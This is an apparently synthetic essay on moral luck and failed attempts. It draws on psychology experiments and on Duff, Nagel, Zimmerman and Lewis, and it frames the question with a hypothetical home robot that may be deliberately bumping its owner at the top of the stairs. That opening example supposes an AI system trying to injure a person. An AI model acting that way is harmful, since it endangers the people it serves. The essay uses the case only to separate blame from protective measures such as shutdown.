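# Intentions versus outcomes: judging a robot that tried to cause harm and failed

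## The question, the terms and an example

When people judge a harmful act, they usually ask what the agent was trying to do and what happened as a result. An agent is anything that acts, which certainly includes people, arguably animals, and possibly machines. In a deliberate stabbing, the intention and the outcome are both bad, and in an uneventful dinner neither is. In a failed attack, the attacker intended an injury but caused none, so someone who looks only at the intention will disagree with someone who looks only at the outcome.

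Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about failed attempts, and psychologists have run experiments on them, mostly with a human as the attacker. Robots that move around people's homes complicate the issue, because we can't assume that a robot tries to do anything. They also make it practical, because someone has to decide whether the robot stays in the house. A robot that acts as if to injure someone and fails raises two questions. Who, if anyone, deserves blame? What can we infer from the episode about future danger?

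### A robot at the head of the stairs

In a hypothetical example, an adult man shares his house with a 25-kilogram home robot. One evening, while he is standing at the top of the stairs, the robot runs into him. He keeps his footing because the robot is too light to knock him down. On a second evening it waits until his hands are full before running into him again. On a third evening it comes from the side. He is unhurt each time. The robot's maker is planning a successor that will weigh 70 kilograms.

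"Waits" means only that the robot stayed still while the man's hands were free and moved once they were full. The facts don't establish what produced that timing. No one is injured on any of the three evenings, but the robot's manner changes, so if the third evening seems more worrying than the first, the outcome can't be the reason.

Intention and outcome can combine in four ways, and the staircase example has a version for each. "Harm" here means physical injury. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, a psychological study of how people judge short stories, restricts its material in the same way.

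| | The man is injured | The man is unhurt |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot moves in order to injure him** | Intended harm: it pushes him so that he will fall, and he breaks a wrist | Attempted harm: it pushes him so that he will fall, and he keeps his footing |
| **The robot neither aims at an injury nor foresees one** | Accidental harm: it misjudges the corner, bumps him, and he breaks a wrist | Neither: it misjudges the corner, bumps him, and he keeps his footing |

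Psychologists use much the same grid with slightly different labels. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) use "effective harm" for the table's intended harm and "no harm" for the case with neither intent nor harm.

All three evenings belong in the right-hand column. The row depends on what the robot was trying to do when it moved, and it may differ between evenings. For example, the first bump could be a steering error and the second something else.

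### Intention

An agent's intention is the result it acts in order to bring about. This wording comes from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. His *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* separates an action's intended effects from its foreseen side-effects, which the agent expects and may even welcome but does not act to bring about. If the robot had pushed past the man to reach its charger, and its software had predicted the collision, then by Duff's distinction the robot would have foreseen hitting him without intending to.

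People use "intention" more loosely in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three uses of the idea: a person can intend to finish an essay by the end of the month, can type with the intention of writing its first sentence, and can type intentionally. The staircase example turns on the second use, the intention with which the robot moves. The word "intentionally" applies more widely. In a case adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern realises that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm.

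The table has no category for the man at the pump. He foresaw the poisoning, so it was not an accident, but he did not act in order to cause it. A home robot could be in the same position if it predicted a fall and kept moving towards its charger anyway. Classifying that as a steering error would be a mistake.

An attempt also requires more than an intention. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes preparation, such as buying flour and eggs with the intention of baking, from starting to bake, such as turning on the oven the following week. This difference may matter in ethics and criminal law, according to the entry. On the second evening, the robot's wait would by itself be preparation at most. If the robot did attempt harm, the attempt began when it moved. An attempt doesn't have to succeed, just as a pedestrian who steps off the kerb is already crossing the road even if a car hits him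 at once.

### Blame, wrongness and punishment

When people blame a hurricane for a wrecked harbour, or the cat for knocking over the vase, they mean only that it caused the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets this causal sense aside, as most philosophers do. Blame in the fuller sense means holding an agent at fault for an act. The robot is plainly to blame for the bumps on the stairs in the causal sense, but that does little to settle whether it was at fault.

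Philosophers disagree about what blame involves. Pamela Hieronymi once argued that to blame someone is to judge that he has shown ill will. R. Jay Wallace thinks blame requires an emotion such as resentment or indignation. T. M. Scanlon thinks it requires a judgment that the other person has damaged the relationship, plus a change in one's own attitudes and intentions towards him. Others treat blame as a form of protest, whatever feelings go with it. These differences matter more for a robot than for a burglar. The man on the stairs might well get angry with the machine, or stop trusting it, without believing that it has a will, but he could hardly judge that it bore him ill will unless he believed it had one. Anger alone is a poor guide in any case. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked in *The Common Law* that even civilised people kick a door when it pinches a finger.

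Judging an act wrong means judging that it breaks a standard people ought to keep. Blame adds a response to the agent, so someone can judge an act wrong without blaming the agent for it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a criminal can recognise that his partner's crime was wrong and still feel only admiration for how well the partner carried it out.

A person can also be responsible without being to blame. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, discusses the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people only by killing one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that some people would not blame a person who does this, even though that person is definitely responsible for the death.

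Punishment goes further than blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), legal punishment imposes something on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, and whoever imposes it claims the authority to do so and intends it both as a burden and as a condemnation. Both intentions are required. A parking ticket is a burden, but the council may issue it purely to keep the street clear, without meaning to condemn anyone. A court could also convict a defendant and condemn what he did without imposing a sentence. So if the man on the stairs switches his robot off for good, he punishes it only if he means the shutdown both to burden the robot and to condemn it. If he just wants to use his staircase safely, the shutdown isn't punishment.

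### Capacity to harm

An agent's capacity to harm is how likely its attempt is to succeed and how badly it could injure someone. For a robot, this depends on mass, strength, tools, access and safeguards. At the same speed, the planned 70-kilogram machine would have 2.8 times the momentum and kinetic energy of the present one. The surroundings also matter. A push at the top of a staircase could cause a worse injury than the same push in the middle of a carpet, and a locked gate across the landing would reduce either model's capacity to harm.

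Something can have the capacity to cause harm without intending harm or being at fault, as a badly fixed wardrobe does. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the law of torts, which deals with compensation for harm, classes dogs as objects despite their capacity to injure, and treats AI systems the same way, as things that can cause damage but cannot bear responsibility for it. Any responsibility then has to fall on a person. Philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine's act seems to call for blame but neither the machine nor any person is a fitting target.

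### Answering for the past and guarding against the future

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes a backward-looking use of the word, tied to blame, punishment and desert, from a forward-looking use that concerns a person's duties. Being responsible in the backward-looking sense means being a fitting target of blame, punishment or a demand to answer for past conduct. Protective measures, such as restraining the robot, supervising it or removing it from the house, aim to prevent future harm and need not imply that anyone is at fault. Health authorities, for example, quarantine carriers of an infectious disease without accusing them of anything.

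According to Holmes, the Athenians cast stones and pieces of steel beyond their borders if these had killed someone. He took the purpose to be expiation, or making amends for the death. A modern city might remove the same loose stone, but only to keep it from falling on anyone else.

Punishment and protection overlap in practice, which is one reason people confuse them. A prison sentence condemns a burglar and also keeps him out of other people's houses. Lawyers call the second effect incapacitation, and consequentialists, who justify punishment by its benefits, commonly list it as one way punishment reduces crime. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists deny that incapacitation is a genuinely punitive aim.

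For someone concerned with the past, a failed attempt matters because of what the agent was trying to do. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* quotes P. F. Strawson's classic example of someone treading on my hand. It may hurt just as much if he does it by accident while trying to help me as if he does it out of malice, but I resent the malicious step in a way that I don't resent the accidental one. Holmes wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked".

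Strawson's two cases both have a painful outcome, whereas nobody is injured on the staircase. That makes the attempt hard to fit into some theories. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), for example, starts from the principle that nobody is blameworthy for an outcome without being responsible for it. The principle applies easily to the broken wrist. If no wrist is broken, anyone who wants to blame the robot or its maker has to blame them for something else, presumably the attempt itself or the conduct that allowed it. They then have to say whether the lucky result should lessen the blame. This is the problem of moral luck, which arises because blame seems to depend on matters outside the agent's control, such as whether a shot hits.

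For someone concerned with protection, a failed attempt helps predict what may happen next. The man wants to know whether it will happen again on a fourth evening, and whether he will keep his footing if it does. He has reason to keep the robot away from the stairs whether it runs into people at the top because of a faulty sensor or because it is trying to hurt them. The two causes might need different remedies, since a technician can replace a sensor, but neither remedy has to wait until someone decides who was at fault.

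The planned successor matters a great deal for protection but has no bearing on blame. It doesn't change what the 25-kilogram robot did, and nobody can blame the successor for bumps that happened before it existed. But if it moves in the same way, we can no longer count on the man being able to keep his footing.

A person can also be blamed when nobody needs protection from him. A man who once tried to push his brother downstairs can still be blamed for it decades later, even if illness has since confined him to bed and he no longer threatens anyone.

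*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes forward-looking responsibility as an obligation, attached to a person's role, to guard against a type of harm. A driver must guard against collisions, for example, and a surgeon against harm in the operation. On this view, responsibility for past harm depends on these duties, which also determine its scope. Suppose the robot's maker has a duty to guard against collisions on stairs, learns what happened on the second evening, and does nothing. The maker may then have to answer for failing to protect the man, even if the robot is no more a candidate for blame than the wardrobe.

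### Why the robot's intention is an open question

In the psychologists' experiments, the character's intention is never in much doubt because the experimenters write it into the story, but nobody provides such a story for the robot on the stairs. The vignettes in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* state what the character believes before he acts, and the reader can infer from this whether he means harm. Li and colleagues also test whether their readers have understood the character's intention.

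Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* defines intention relative to a probability measure and a utility function, roughly how likely the agent takes each result to be and how much it values each result. We can't infer either from three bumps on a landing. A machine that put a positive value on the man's fall might behave in exactly this way, but so might one whose cameras lose track of a person with his arms round a laundry basket. Telling these machines apart is a separate problem, and until someone does, we can't assign the three evenings to a row of the table, because we know the outcome but not the intention.

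## A failed poisoning: why people condemn an attempt that harms no one

Grace is touring a chemical factory with a friend and stops to pour them both some coffee. Beside the pot is a container of sugar that somebody has wrongly labelled "toxic", and Grace believes the label. She stirs a spoonful into her friend's cup but puts none in her own. The friend drinks the coffee and is unharmed. In a second version of the story, the powder is poison, but Grace thinks it is sugar. She stirs it into her friend's coffee to be helpful, and her friend dies.

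Most people judge the first Grace more harshly, even though the second Grace's friend is the one who dies. Psychologists have used versions of this pair of stories for nearly twenty years. There is little doubt about the first Grace's intention, unlike that of the robot on the stairs, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for putting what she thinks is poison in someone's coffee and none in her own.

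### Separating belief from outcome

*The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) varied the character's belief and the outcome separately, which gives the same four combinations as the staircase table. Comparing two versions that differ only in the character's belief isolates the effect of that belief, and the effect of the outcome can be isolated in the same way. Comparing only a successful poisoner with a harmless host would not show whether readers were reacting to the poisoner's belief or to the death.

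The ratings that Gan, Lu and colleagues (2016) report in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* show how this works. They gave 27 students in Beijing four versions each of 40 stories from Young's earlier work. The students rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible), with these average results:

| | Someone is harmed | Nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **The character means harm** | 1.29 | 2.32 |
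| **The character means no harm** | 3.48 | 5.86 |

In the right-hand column, where nobody is hurt, a harmful intention lowers the rating by about three and a half points. The victim's escape raises the rating by only one point in the top row, where the intention is harmful. The students also rated a failed attempt more than a point worse than an accident that hurt someone. A bad outcome still lowered the character's rating by more than two points when she meant no harm.

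American students also tend to judge by intention. In *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) gave 157 undergraduates in Boston one failed attempt and one accident each, using the coffee story and another about a swimmer and some jellyfish. Only a third of them ever judged permissibility by the outcome, either excusing the attempt or condemning the accident, and 35% ever judged punishment that way. On each question, the rest judged both cases by what the character meant to do.

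### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Someone can think Grace's act very wrong and still be unsure how much to punish her. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) tested whether people judge an act differently when asked how wrong it is than when asked how much to punish it. For each question, 160 participants each read eight short stories online. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds the other end. Versions of the story differ in whether Jenny believes the heat will travel and burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether her partner gets burned or lets go in time. Cushman varied these three factors independently because philosophers disagree about how belief and desire combine into an intention.

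Separate groups rated how wrong the act was, how permissible it was, how much blame the character deserved and how much punishment. Cushman then worked out how much of the variation between versions of the same story came from each ingredient. (Interactions between ingredients and statistical error account for the remainder.)

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
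| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether the partner's hand was burned hardly affected judgments of wrongness, but it considerably affected blame and punishment. When Jenny meant to burn her partner and failed, the failure reduced blame and punishment significantly more than it reduced wrongness. Even so, belief remained the largest influence on all four judgments. People assigned blame even when no harm occurred, contrary to what an older school of psychologists had expected.

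Belief also affected people's judgments more than desire did. In Cushman's example, I do wrong if I serve a guest a cake that I believe is poisonous, even if I have no wish to hurt him. Hoping that a cake is poisonous is harmless if I don't believe at all that it is. This suggests that people condemn not only those who intend harm in Duff's sense, but also those who expect to cause it and go ahead for other reasons, so they would probably condemn the man at the pump. Cushman concedes that his readers may have inferred desires from the stated beliefs, which would make it harder to separate the effects of the two.

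A later study with a different method supports the punishment result. Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, asked 80 psychology students in France to hand out up to six penalty tokens. In one story Valerie, who has to drive home, asks Cindy to order her a non-alcoholic cocktail, and Cindy orders one that she thinks is alcoholic. The students first handed out tokens knowing only this, then started over after learning whether Valerie had an accident. The penalty depended on Cindy's intention, the outcome and whether she had caused it.

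The 3% figure for permissibility looks less reliable. Gan and colleagues also asked about permissibility, and in Beijing the outcome changed ratings by one to two points on a seven-point scale. Their students saw all four versions of every story, which may have drawn attention to the differences, while Cushman's participants saw each story only once.

### Two processes and a plate of hazelnuts

To explain his results, Cushman proposes that people use two separate processes when they judge an act. In one, they start from a harmful result and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the action and consider the beliefs and desires behind it. The two processes can conflict. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility come mainly from the second, while blame and punishment draw on both.

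When Grace kills her friend by accident, people see that she caused the death but also that she meant no harm, so the blame they give her is a compromise between the two judgments. When she stirs in sugar believing it is poison, no harm results, so people judge her by her state of mind. Cushman uses this difference to explain why people readily punish attempts that hurt no one.

The theory also makes an odd prediction about failed attempts in which the victim comes to harm in some unrelated way. People now have a harm to explain, so they look for its cause and find that it wasn't the attacker. They should then judge him more leniently than if the victim had stayed healthy, although he did the same thing in both cases.

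To test this, Cushman wrote a story about two runners. Brown is certain that his rival Smith has a deadly allergy to poppy seeds, so he sprinkles some on Smith's salad at a banquet. Brown is wrong, and the seeds do nothing. In one version, Smith finishes his salad and is fine. In the other, he dies because the salad already contains hazelnuts, which he is allergic to. Two hundred people read each version and sentenced Brown. When Smith lived, 19.5% of readers gave Brown no prison time, compared with 34.5% when the hazelnuts killed Smith. In a second sample of 100 people per version, the figures were 16% and 45%.

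Cushman calls this "blame blocking". Among people who gave Brown any sentence, its length did not differ reliably between the versions, which suggests that the hazelnuts either stopped a reader from considering Brown's malice or had no effect. Cushman is cautious about this interpretation because it rests partly on failing to find a difference and on a single pair of stories. The broader effect has stronger support, because it also appeared when he rewrote the eight settings of the earlier experiments. In Jenny's story, for example, her partner now let go in time and then burned himself on another piece of metal.

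Other psychologists think that outcomes affect blame partly because people infer carelessness from them. *Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), describes studies in which people inferred more negligence when the harm was severe. After a death, readers may decide that Grace should have checked what was in the container. This explains judgments of accidents better than judgments of failed attempts, because people don't blame a poisoner for failing to check that her poison was real. The review also reports that bad outcomes increase punishment directly, even after researchers account for perceived negligence.

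Sympathy for the victim may be another reason why the first Grace gets less blame than a poisoner who succeeds, since a failed attempt causes no pain to sympathise with. In a brain-imaging study, *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) found that brain regions associated with empathy for pain helped to register harmful outcomes, and that people with more activity in these regions judged more severely.

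### Brain damage, age and culture

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, react weakly to events they have to imagine or infer, but more normally to actual outcomes. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) predicted that such patients would be lenient towards failed attempts, because the harm exists only in the attacker's plans. As predicted, the patients judged attempted harms, including attempted murder, more permissible than comparison participants did.

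The finding suggests that a reader can know what Grace believed and still not condemn her, if they have no reaction to the thought of what she was trying to do. This pattern may not be limited to attempts, however. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of brain-injured patients, says that these patients also judge accidents mainly by their outcomes.

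Most other departures from the usual adult pattern are in how people judge accidents, not attempts. Kupfer and colleagues report that people doing a second mental task judge accidents more harshly but are no more forgiving of attempts. Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018), in *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, compared 35 boys in institutional care with 22 boys living with their biological families. The boys in care thought accidental harm was worse than attempted harm, while the other boys thought the opposite, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they judged attempts. A plausible explanation is that excusing an accident takes effort because the reader has to set aside a reaction to someone's injury, whereas a failed attempt causes no injury to react to.

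Young children also judge largely by results. According to Kupfer and colleagues, three-year-olds often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident naughty, but their views on punishment still depend on outcomes until about seven. Adults become harsher about accidents again between roughly sixty and ninety.

Kupfer and colleagues cite evidence that children often understand that an act was unintended and condemn it anyway, perhaps because they think people ought to be careful. Even very young children can judge by intention when the experimenter makes the intention obvious enough. Children's judgments of wrongness come to depend on intentions earlier than their judgments of punishment do, which fits Cushman's theory.

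Societies also differ in how much weight they give to intentions. Kupfer and colleagues describe a 2016 comparison by Barrett and others, in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to a wrongdoer's state of mind than people in eight small-scale societies did. Anthropologists have also reported that people in some Pacific societies believe nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, and settle disputes by looking at actions and consequences.

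In every society in the comparison, the weight people gave to intentions changed from one scenario to the next, so it would be wrong to divide the world into societies that care about intentions and societies that don't. Among the Turkana, an East African people whose men raid for cattle, when a man is accused of deserting a raid, people explicitly discuss his motives, such as cowardice, before anyone punishes him.

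### Prediction, teaching and ill will

Grace's friend has a practical reason to care that Grace thought the sugar was poison. Someone who tries to poison a cup of coffee may try again, and next time the label may be correct. Young gave this explanation to MIT News when discussing the patients with brain damage: "We don't want people wishing harm on us, even if they fail." Kupfer and colleagues see this concern with intent as part of how people choose partners. People who can tell malice from clumsiness can avoid dangerous companions without losing harmless ones.

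If people judge intentions in order to predict behavior, a failure like Grace's should make almost no difference, because the wrong label was somebody else's mistake and reveals nothing about her. Failing because she lost her nerve would be different, since she might lose it next time too. Intentions should also matter more where people can choose whom they deal with, which is how Kupfer and colleagues explain the differences between societies. Someone whose family ties determine most of his dealings can make less use of learning that his cousin is malicious. But prediction doesn't fully explain blame, since it gives no reason to keep blaming the bedridden man who once tried to push his brother downstairs.

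Blame might instead be a way of teaching. Punishment discourages a wrongdoer, and anyone watching, from doing the same again. It is less clear whether this is a reason to punish failed attempts. Kupfer and colleagues point out that punishing outcomes alone may deter harm well enough, particularly when intentions are hard to establish. Anyone can claim to have thought the powder was sugar. But if people punish only harm, Grace may learn only to check her poison more carefully. To discourage the decision to poison someone, people have to respond to it even when it harms no one.

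The teaching explanation therefore allows for punishing failed attempts, perhaps less than successful ones, which is roughly what Cushman found. This is only weak support for the explanation, since it could also have fit several other results.

P. F. Strawson offered a different account in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". He argued that our resentment depends on the quality of a person's will towards us, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that their conduct shows. We feel indignation when we see ill will directed at someone else. We tend to suspend these feelings towards a small child or a severely deranged person and think about how to manage or treat them.

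On Strawson's account, an excuse works by showing that the conduct did not express ill will. The Grace whose friend died has a good excuse, because she thought the poison was sugar. The Grace who tried to poison her friend cannot excuse herself by saying that it turned out to be sugar, since her attitude to her friend was the same whatever the container held.

If Strawson is right, then, people should resent a failed attempt as much as a successful one. This fits Cushman's results for wrongness, which hardly depended on the outcome. But Strawson was writing about blame, and the outcome accounts for 22% of the variation in blame. Cushman rejected an explanation that would help Strawson, which is that some participants used "blame" in the causal sense, as when people blame a hurricane for damage. Punishment has no such causal sense, and it depended on the outcome almost as much. So either people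 blame others for something besides ill will, or some of their blame is misplaced.

None of these accounts explains why the hazelnuts affect how people judge Brown. He is equally likely to try again, has the same lesson to learn and feels the same ill will toward Smith whether Smith lives or dies.

### Whether the findings justify the practice

The figures above describe how people judge, so someone who thinks it a mistake to condemn a person who has hurt nobody could accept them all. The language of the research can make the figures seem to prove more than that. Young, Bechara and colleagues take ordinary adult judgment as the standard when they say in their title that brain damage "impairs" judgment of harmful intent, as do psychologists who call judgment by intention "mature". If condemning failed attempts were an error, the patients would be judging correctly. Few people will believe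 that, but they need reasons other than the ratings to reject it.

The explanations can also serve as justifications, provided that their factual assumptions are true. If people who have attempted a poisoning are more likely than others to attempt one in future, Grace's friends are right to be wary of her. That seems very likely, but these experiments didn't test it, since participants judged Grace on a single cup of coffee. Punishing her as a lesson makes sense only if it changes her behaviour or someone else's. Even if both assumptions are true, they justify keeping Grace away from the coffee or making an example of her, but they don't show that she deserves blame.

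Strawson thought the practice of resenting ill will neither needs nor could have an outside justification. In his view, being open to such feelings is part of ordinary relationships, and we couldn't give it up because of a theory, although we can criticise particular judgments from within the practice. This is a reasonable defence of resentment in general, but it is less help in deciding how much a failed attempt should count, because people in different societies weigh intentions against results differently, even though presumably all of them resent ill will.

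Experiments are useful for the kind of criticism Strawson allowed. Most people who saw both versions of the poppy-seed story side by side would probably agree that the hazelnuts should make no difference to Brown's sentence. If so, blame blocking is a mistake by the standards of the people who make it. The ordinary reduction in blame for a failed attempt is harder to dismiss this way, because many people still defend it after noticing that the failure was pure luck.

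## The shooter who misses: whether failure should reduce blame

Pat and Jill each fire a gun at an enemy, intending to kill him. Jill kills her enemy, but Pat's happens to move and the bullet misses. Under English law Jill goes to prison for life for murder, while Pat will probably get a lighter sentence for attempted murder. Duff uses this pair in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* to ask what could justify the difference, given that Pat did everything she could to kill.

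Duff chose the details to exclude easy answers. Pat didn't lose her nerve or aim badly, and nobody stopped her before she pulled the trigger. He asks whether her failure changes what she deserves, and sets aside whether lighter sentences for attempts would reduce crime, for instance by giving someone who has missed a reason not to fire again.

### Control and luck

If a woman steps on my toes because somebody pushed her, I stop blaming her once I find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains this by the Control Principle, which is that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. So we ought not to judge two people differently if they differ only in things neither could control. Pat had no control over whether her victim moved, so she should get the same blame as Jill.

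Yet most people blame murderers more than failed murderers. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in two papers of the 1970s. Williams coined the phrase "moral luck", which he expected to sound like a contradiction. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel observes that a gunman's culpability seems to depend on whether his victim was wearing a bullet-proof vest or a bird flew into the bullet's path.

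Nagel denies that these judgments are just passing reactions to good or bad news. Suppose I have left a baby in the bath with the water running. As I run upstairs, I know that I have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and that I have merely been careless if it hasn't. In the same way, we can say before Pat fires how we will judge her if she hits and if she misses. This shows that people apply a stable rule, though it could still be a bad one.

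He also suggests that in cases of negligence and attempt, overall culpability corresponds to the product of the fault in someone's mind and the seriousness of the outcome. He presumably doesn't mean literal multiplication, because if a clean miss had zero seriousness, Pat would get zero blame, and hardly anyone believes that.

Nagel finds the Control Principle compelling but thinks that applying it consistently would leave almost nothing to judge, because luck affects much more than results. A man who led a harmless life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. People don't choose their temperaments either. So anyone who uses the principle to judge Pat and Jill alike has to explain why it doesn't also excuse the camp officer.

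### The case for equal blame

Michael Zimmerman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes what a person is responsible for from how much she is to blame. In his view, Jill is responsible for more than Pat because only Jill killed someone, but the two are equally to blame.

Zimmerman also accepts most of the consequences that worried Nagel. George shoots Henry after Henry insults him. Georg would have shot Henrik the same way, but he is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as blameworthy as George, although there is no act or plan to blame him for. Many people will find this incredible, but they can still deny that luck in results affects blame. Pat, unlike Georg, formed an intention and fired a gun, which gives us plenty to blame her for. But that stopping point is hard to defend on principle, since whether a person ever forms such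 an intention is also partly luck.

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, describe two reckless drivers. Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light. Arnold gets home safely, while Brian kills a pedestrian. Most people would say that Brian did something worse. They are right if they mean only that the results were worse, just as one earthquake is worse than another because it kills more people. But nobody blames an earthquake, so the worse results don't show that Brian is more to blame.

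Nagel would reply that results determine what a person has done, and Brian killed someone. Enoch and Marmor answer that a true description of an action doesn't settle what the agent is to blame for. If the pedestrian was about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian also prevented the cure, but we wouldn't blame him for millions of deaths. One could object that a drunk driver can foresee killing a pedestrian but can't foresee preventing a cure. That difference doesn't justify blaming Brian more than Arnold, though, because Arnold could foresee killing a pedestrian just as well.

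They then distinguish being blameworthy from the reactions that usually go with blame, such as punishment, anger and remorse. Two people can be equally blameworthy while there are good reasons to react to them differently. One reason is that outcomes can be evidence. We rarely know that two drivers were equally reckless, and a crash is some evidence that the driver who crashed was worse. A gunman's success is also some evidence that he was serious. This probably explains a good deal of everyday leniency. In studies by Kneer and Machery, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who compared two versions of a story that differed only in outcome tended to blame both characters equally. But evidence from outcomes can't explain leniency towards Pat, because we know she missed when her victim moved, and that isn't evidence about her.

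Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels when he runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander doesn't feel it, and we understand why. Enoch and Marmor agree that Brian ought to feel agent-regret, but they deny that this makes him more blameworthy. Because the feeling is appropriate even in people who did nothing wrong, it is a poor guide to who did. They suspect that the feeling comes partly from doubt, since a driver can always wonder whether he might have braked sooner.

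To remove the doubt, Enoch and Marmor imagine someone who has to pull one of two identical handles. One saves a hundred lives and the other does nothing. She guesses wrong, and the hundred people die. Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational for her to reproach herself. That seems a little harsh, but few people would say she was to blame.

According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2014), Williams eventually accepted that we can't morally assess people for what they don't control. But he thought we can assess them ethically for it, and that ethical assessment is more important. On this view, Pat may be as guilty as Jill, but they still differ ethically in an important way.

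### What a death adds

Duff tries to say what that is. He imagines shooting his enemy and being horrified at once by what he has done. He wonders how he can face the man's family as a murderer. Then he walks over to the body and finds that the shot missed and the man has only fainted. "Thank God," he might say, "I didn't kill him."

His relief is partly for the man on the ground and partly for himself, because he has not become a murderer. He still has an attempted murder on his conscience and has to repent of it, but Duff thinks that this is very different from living with a murder. Jill can never undo her victim's death, whereas someone who fails has a second chance to make sure the harm never happens. Because actions aim at success, Duff regards a failed attempt as an incomplete action and thinks we should condemn it as one.

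Duff moves from condemnation to punishment by arguing that a court should use conviction and sentence to tell the offender and everyone else how serious the wrong was. If a court treated Pat and Jill identically, it would imply that it doesn't matter whether the victim lived. Duff quotes a judge sentencing a man who had thrown a corrosive fluid at a girl but didn't burn her. The judge told the man that the lack of injury was no credit to him, but substantially reduced his sentence because of it.

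Duff is right that a failed killer should feel relieved, but Zimmerman can explain this too, as relief at not having a death to answer for. It is also unclear why Pat's sentence has to be shorter. The court has already marked the difference by convicting her of attempted murder instead of murder, and it could still give her the same number of years. Duff could reply that people pay more attention to the sentence than to the name of the offence. That may be true, but it is a claim about how the public understands sentences, and a judge could explain that the sentences match because both women tried to kill.

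Duff admits that his view makes criminal liability partly a matter of luck. That luck affects how severely the courts treat people who have chosen to try to kill someone, but it can't make anyone else guilty.

### Lewis's penal lottery

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a different defence in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, and only Dee hits. They are equally wicked and have imposed equal risks. Punishing Dee more severely doesn't deter killing any better, because nobody who attempts murder makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. Both have shown they are dangerous, so we have as much reason to lock up one as the other.

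Lewis considers and rejects several familiar justifications for punishing failed attempts less than successful ones. One is that a gunman who has missed needs a reason not to fire again, but a court could provide that reason by punishing two attempts more than one. Another is that a successful attempt was probably more wholehearted. Lewis agrees that we may punish wholehearted attempts more, but thinks success is far too unreliable a sign of wholeheartedness. Even if older criminals were more wholehearted on average, we wouldn't give them longer sentences because of their age.

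He then asks us to consider a penal lottery, in which the punishment is a risk of harm. An army that punished a mutinous regiment by executing one soldier in ten was running one. Lewis begins with an explicit lottery for attempted murder and changes it one step at a time:

1. The court works out how great a risk of death the offender imposed on his victim and gives him the same risk. For an 80% risk, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones. For a 40% risk, he draws from four short and six long. A short straw means death and a long one means freedom.
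2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret unless the court convicts.
3. The official announces the result immediately, so everyone at the trial knows what a conviction would lead to.
4. Offenders who win the draw now serve a short prison sentence, so that people take the trial seriously even when they know that the defendant has won.
5. The official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, using a volunteer as the victim. If the volunteer dies, the offender loses.
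6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the offender dies. If the victim lived, the offender serves the short sentence.

Lewis claims that no step makes the system more or less just. The final version is the practice we already have, at least where murderers face execution, and he says his argument works almost unchanged with another maximum penalty. So our practice of punishing Dee more than Dum is just if and only if it would be just to make them draw straws.

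Lewis is unsure whether drawing straws would be just. It gives equally guilty people the same odds, and we accept lotteries as a fair way to distribute burdens we can't divide. But only one of the two men dies. Lewis presents this as an argument between "Yes" and "No", and reports that "Yes" seems to be winning while the truth is somehow on the side of "No". He concludes that the practice is most likely unjust, though he doesn't understand why.

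*Punishment lottery*, a set of class notes from Pomona College in California, records students arguing both sides of this. One objection was that equal risks still lead to unequal punishments, which someone who believes in retribution can't accept. The lecturer compared Dee to a person who buys a lottery ticket and loses, and so can't complain of unfairness. This may answer any complaint from Dee, but the man Dum shot at could also complain, because he never chose to enter the lottery and the person who tried to kill him will soon be free.

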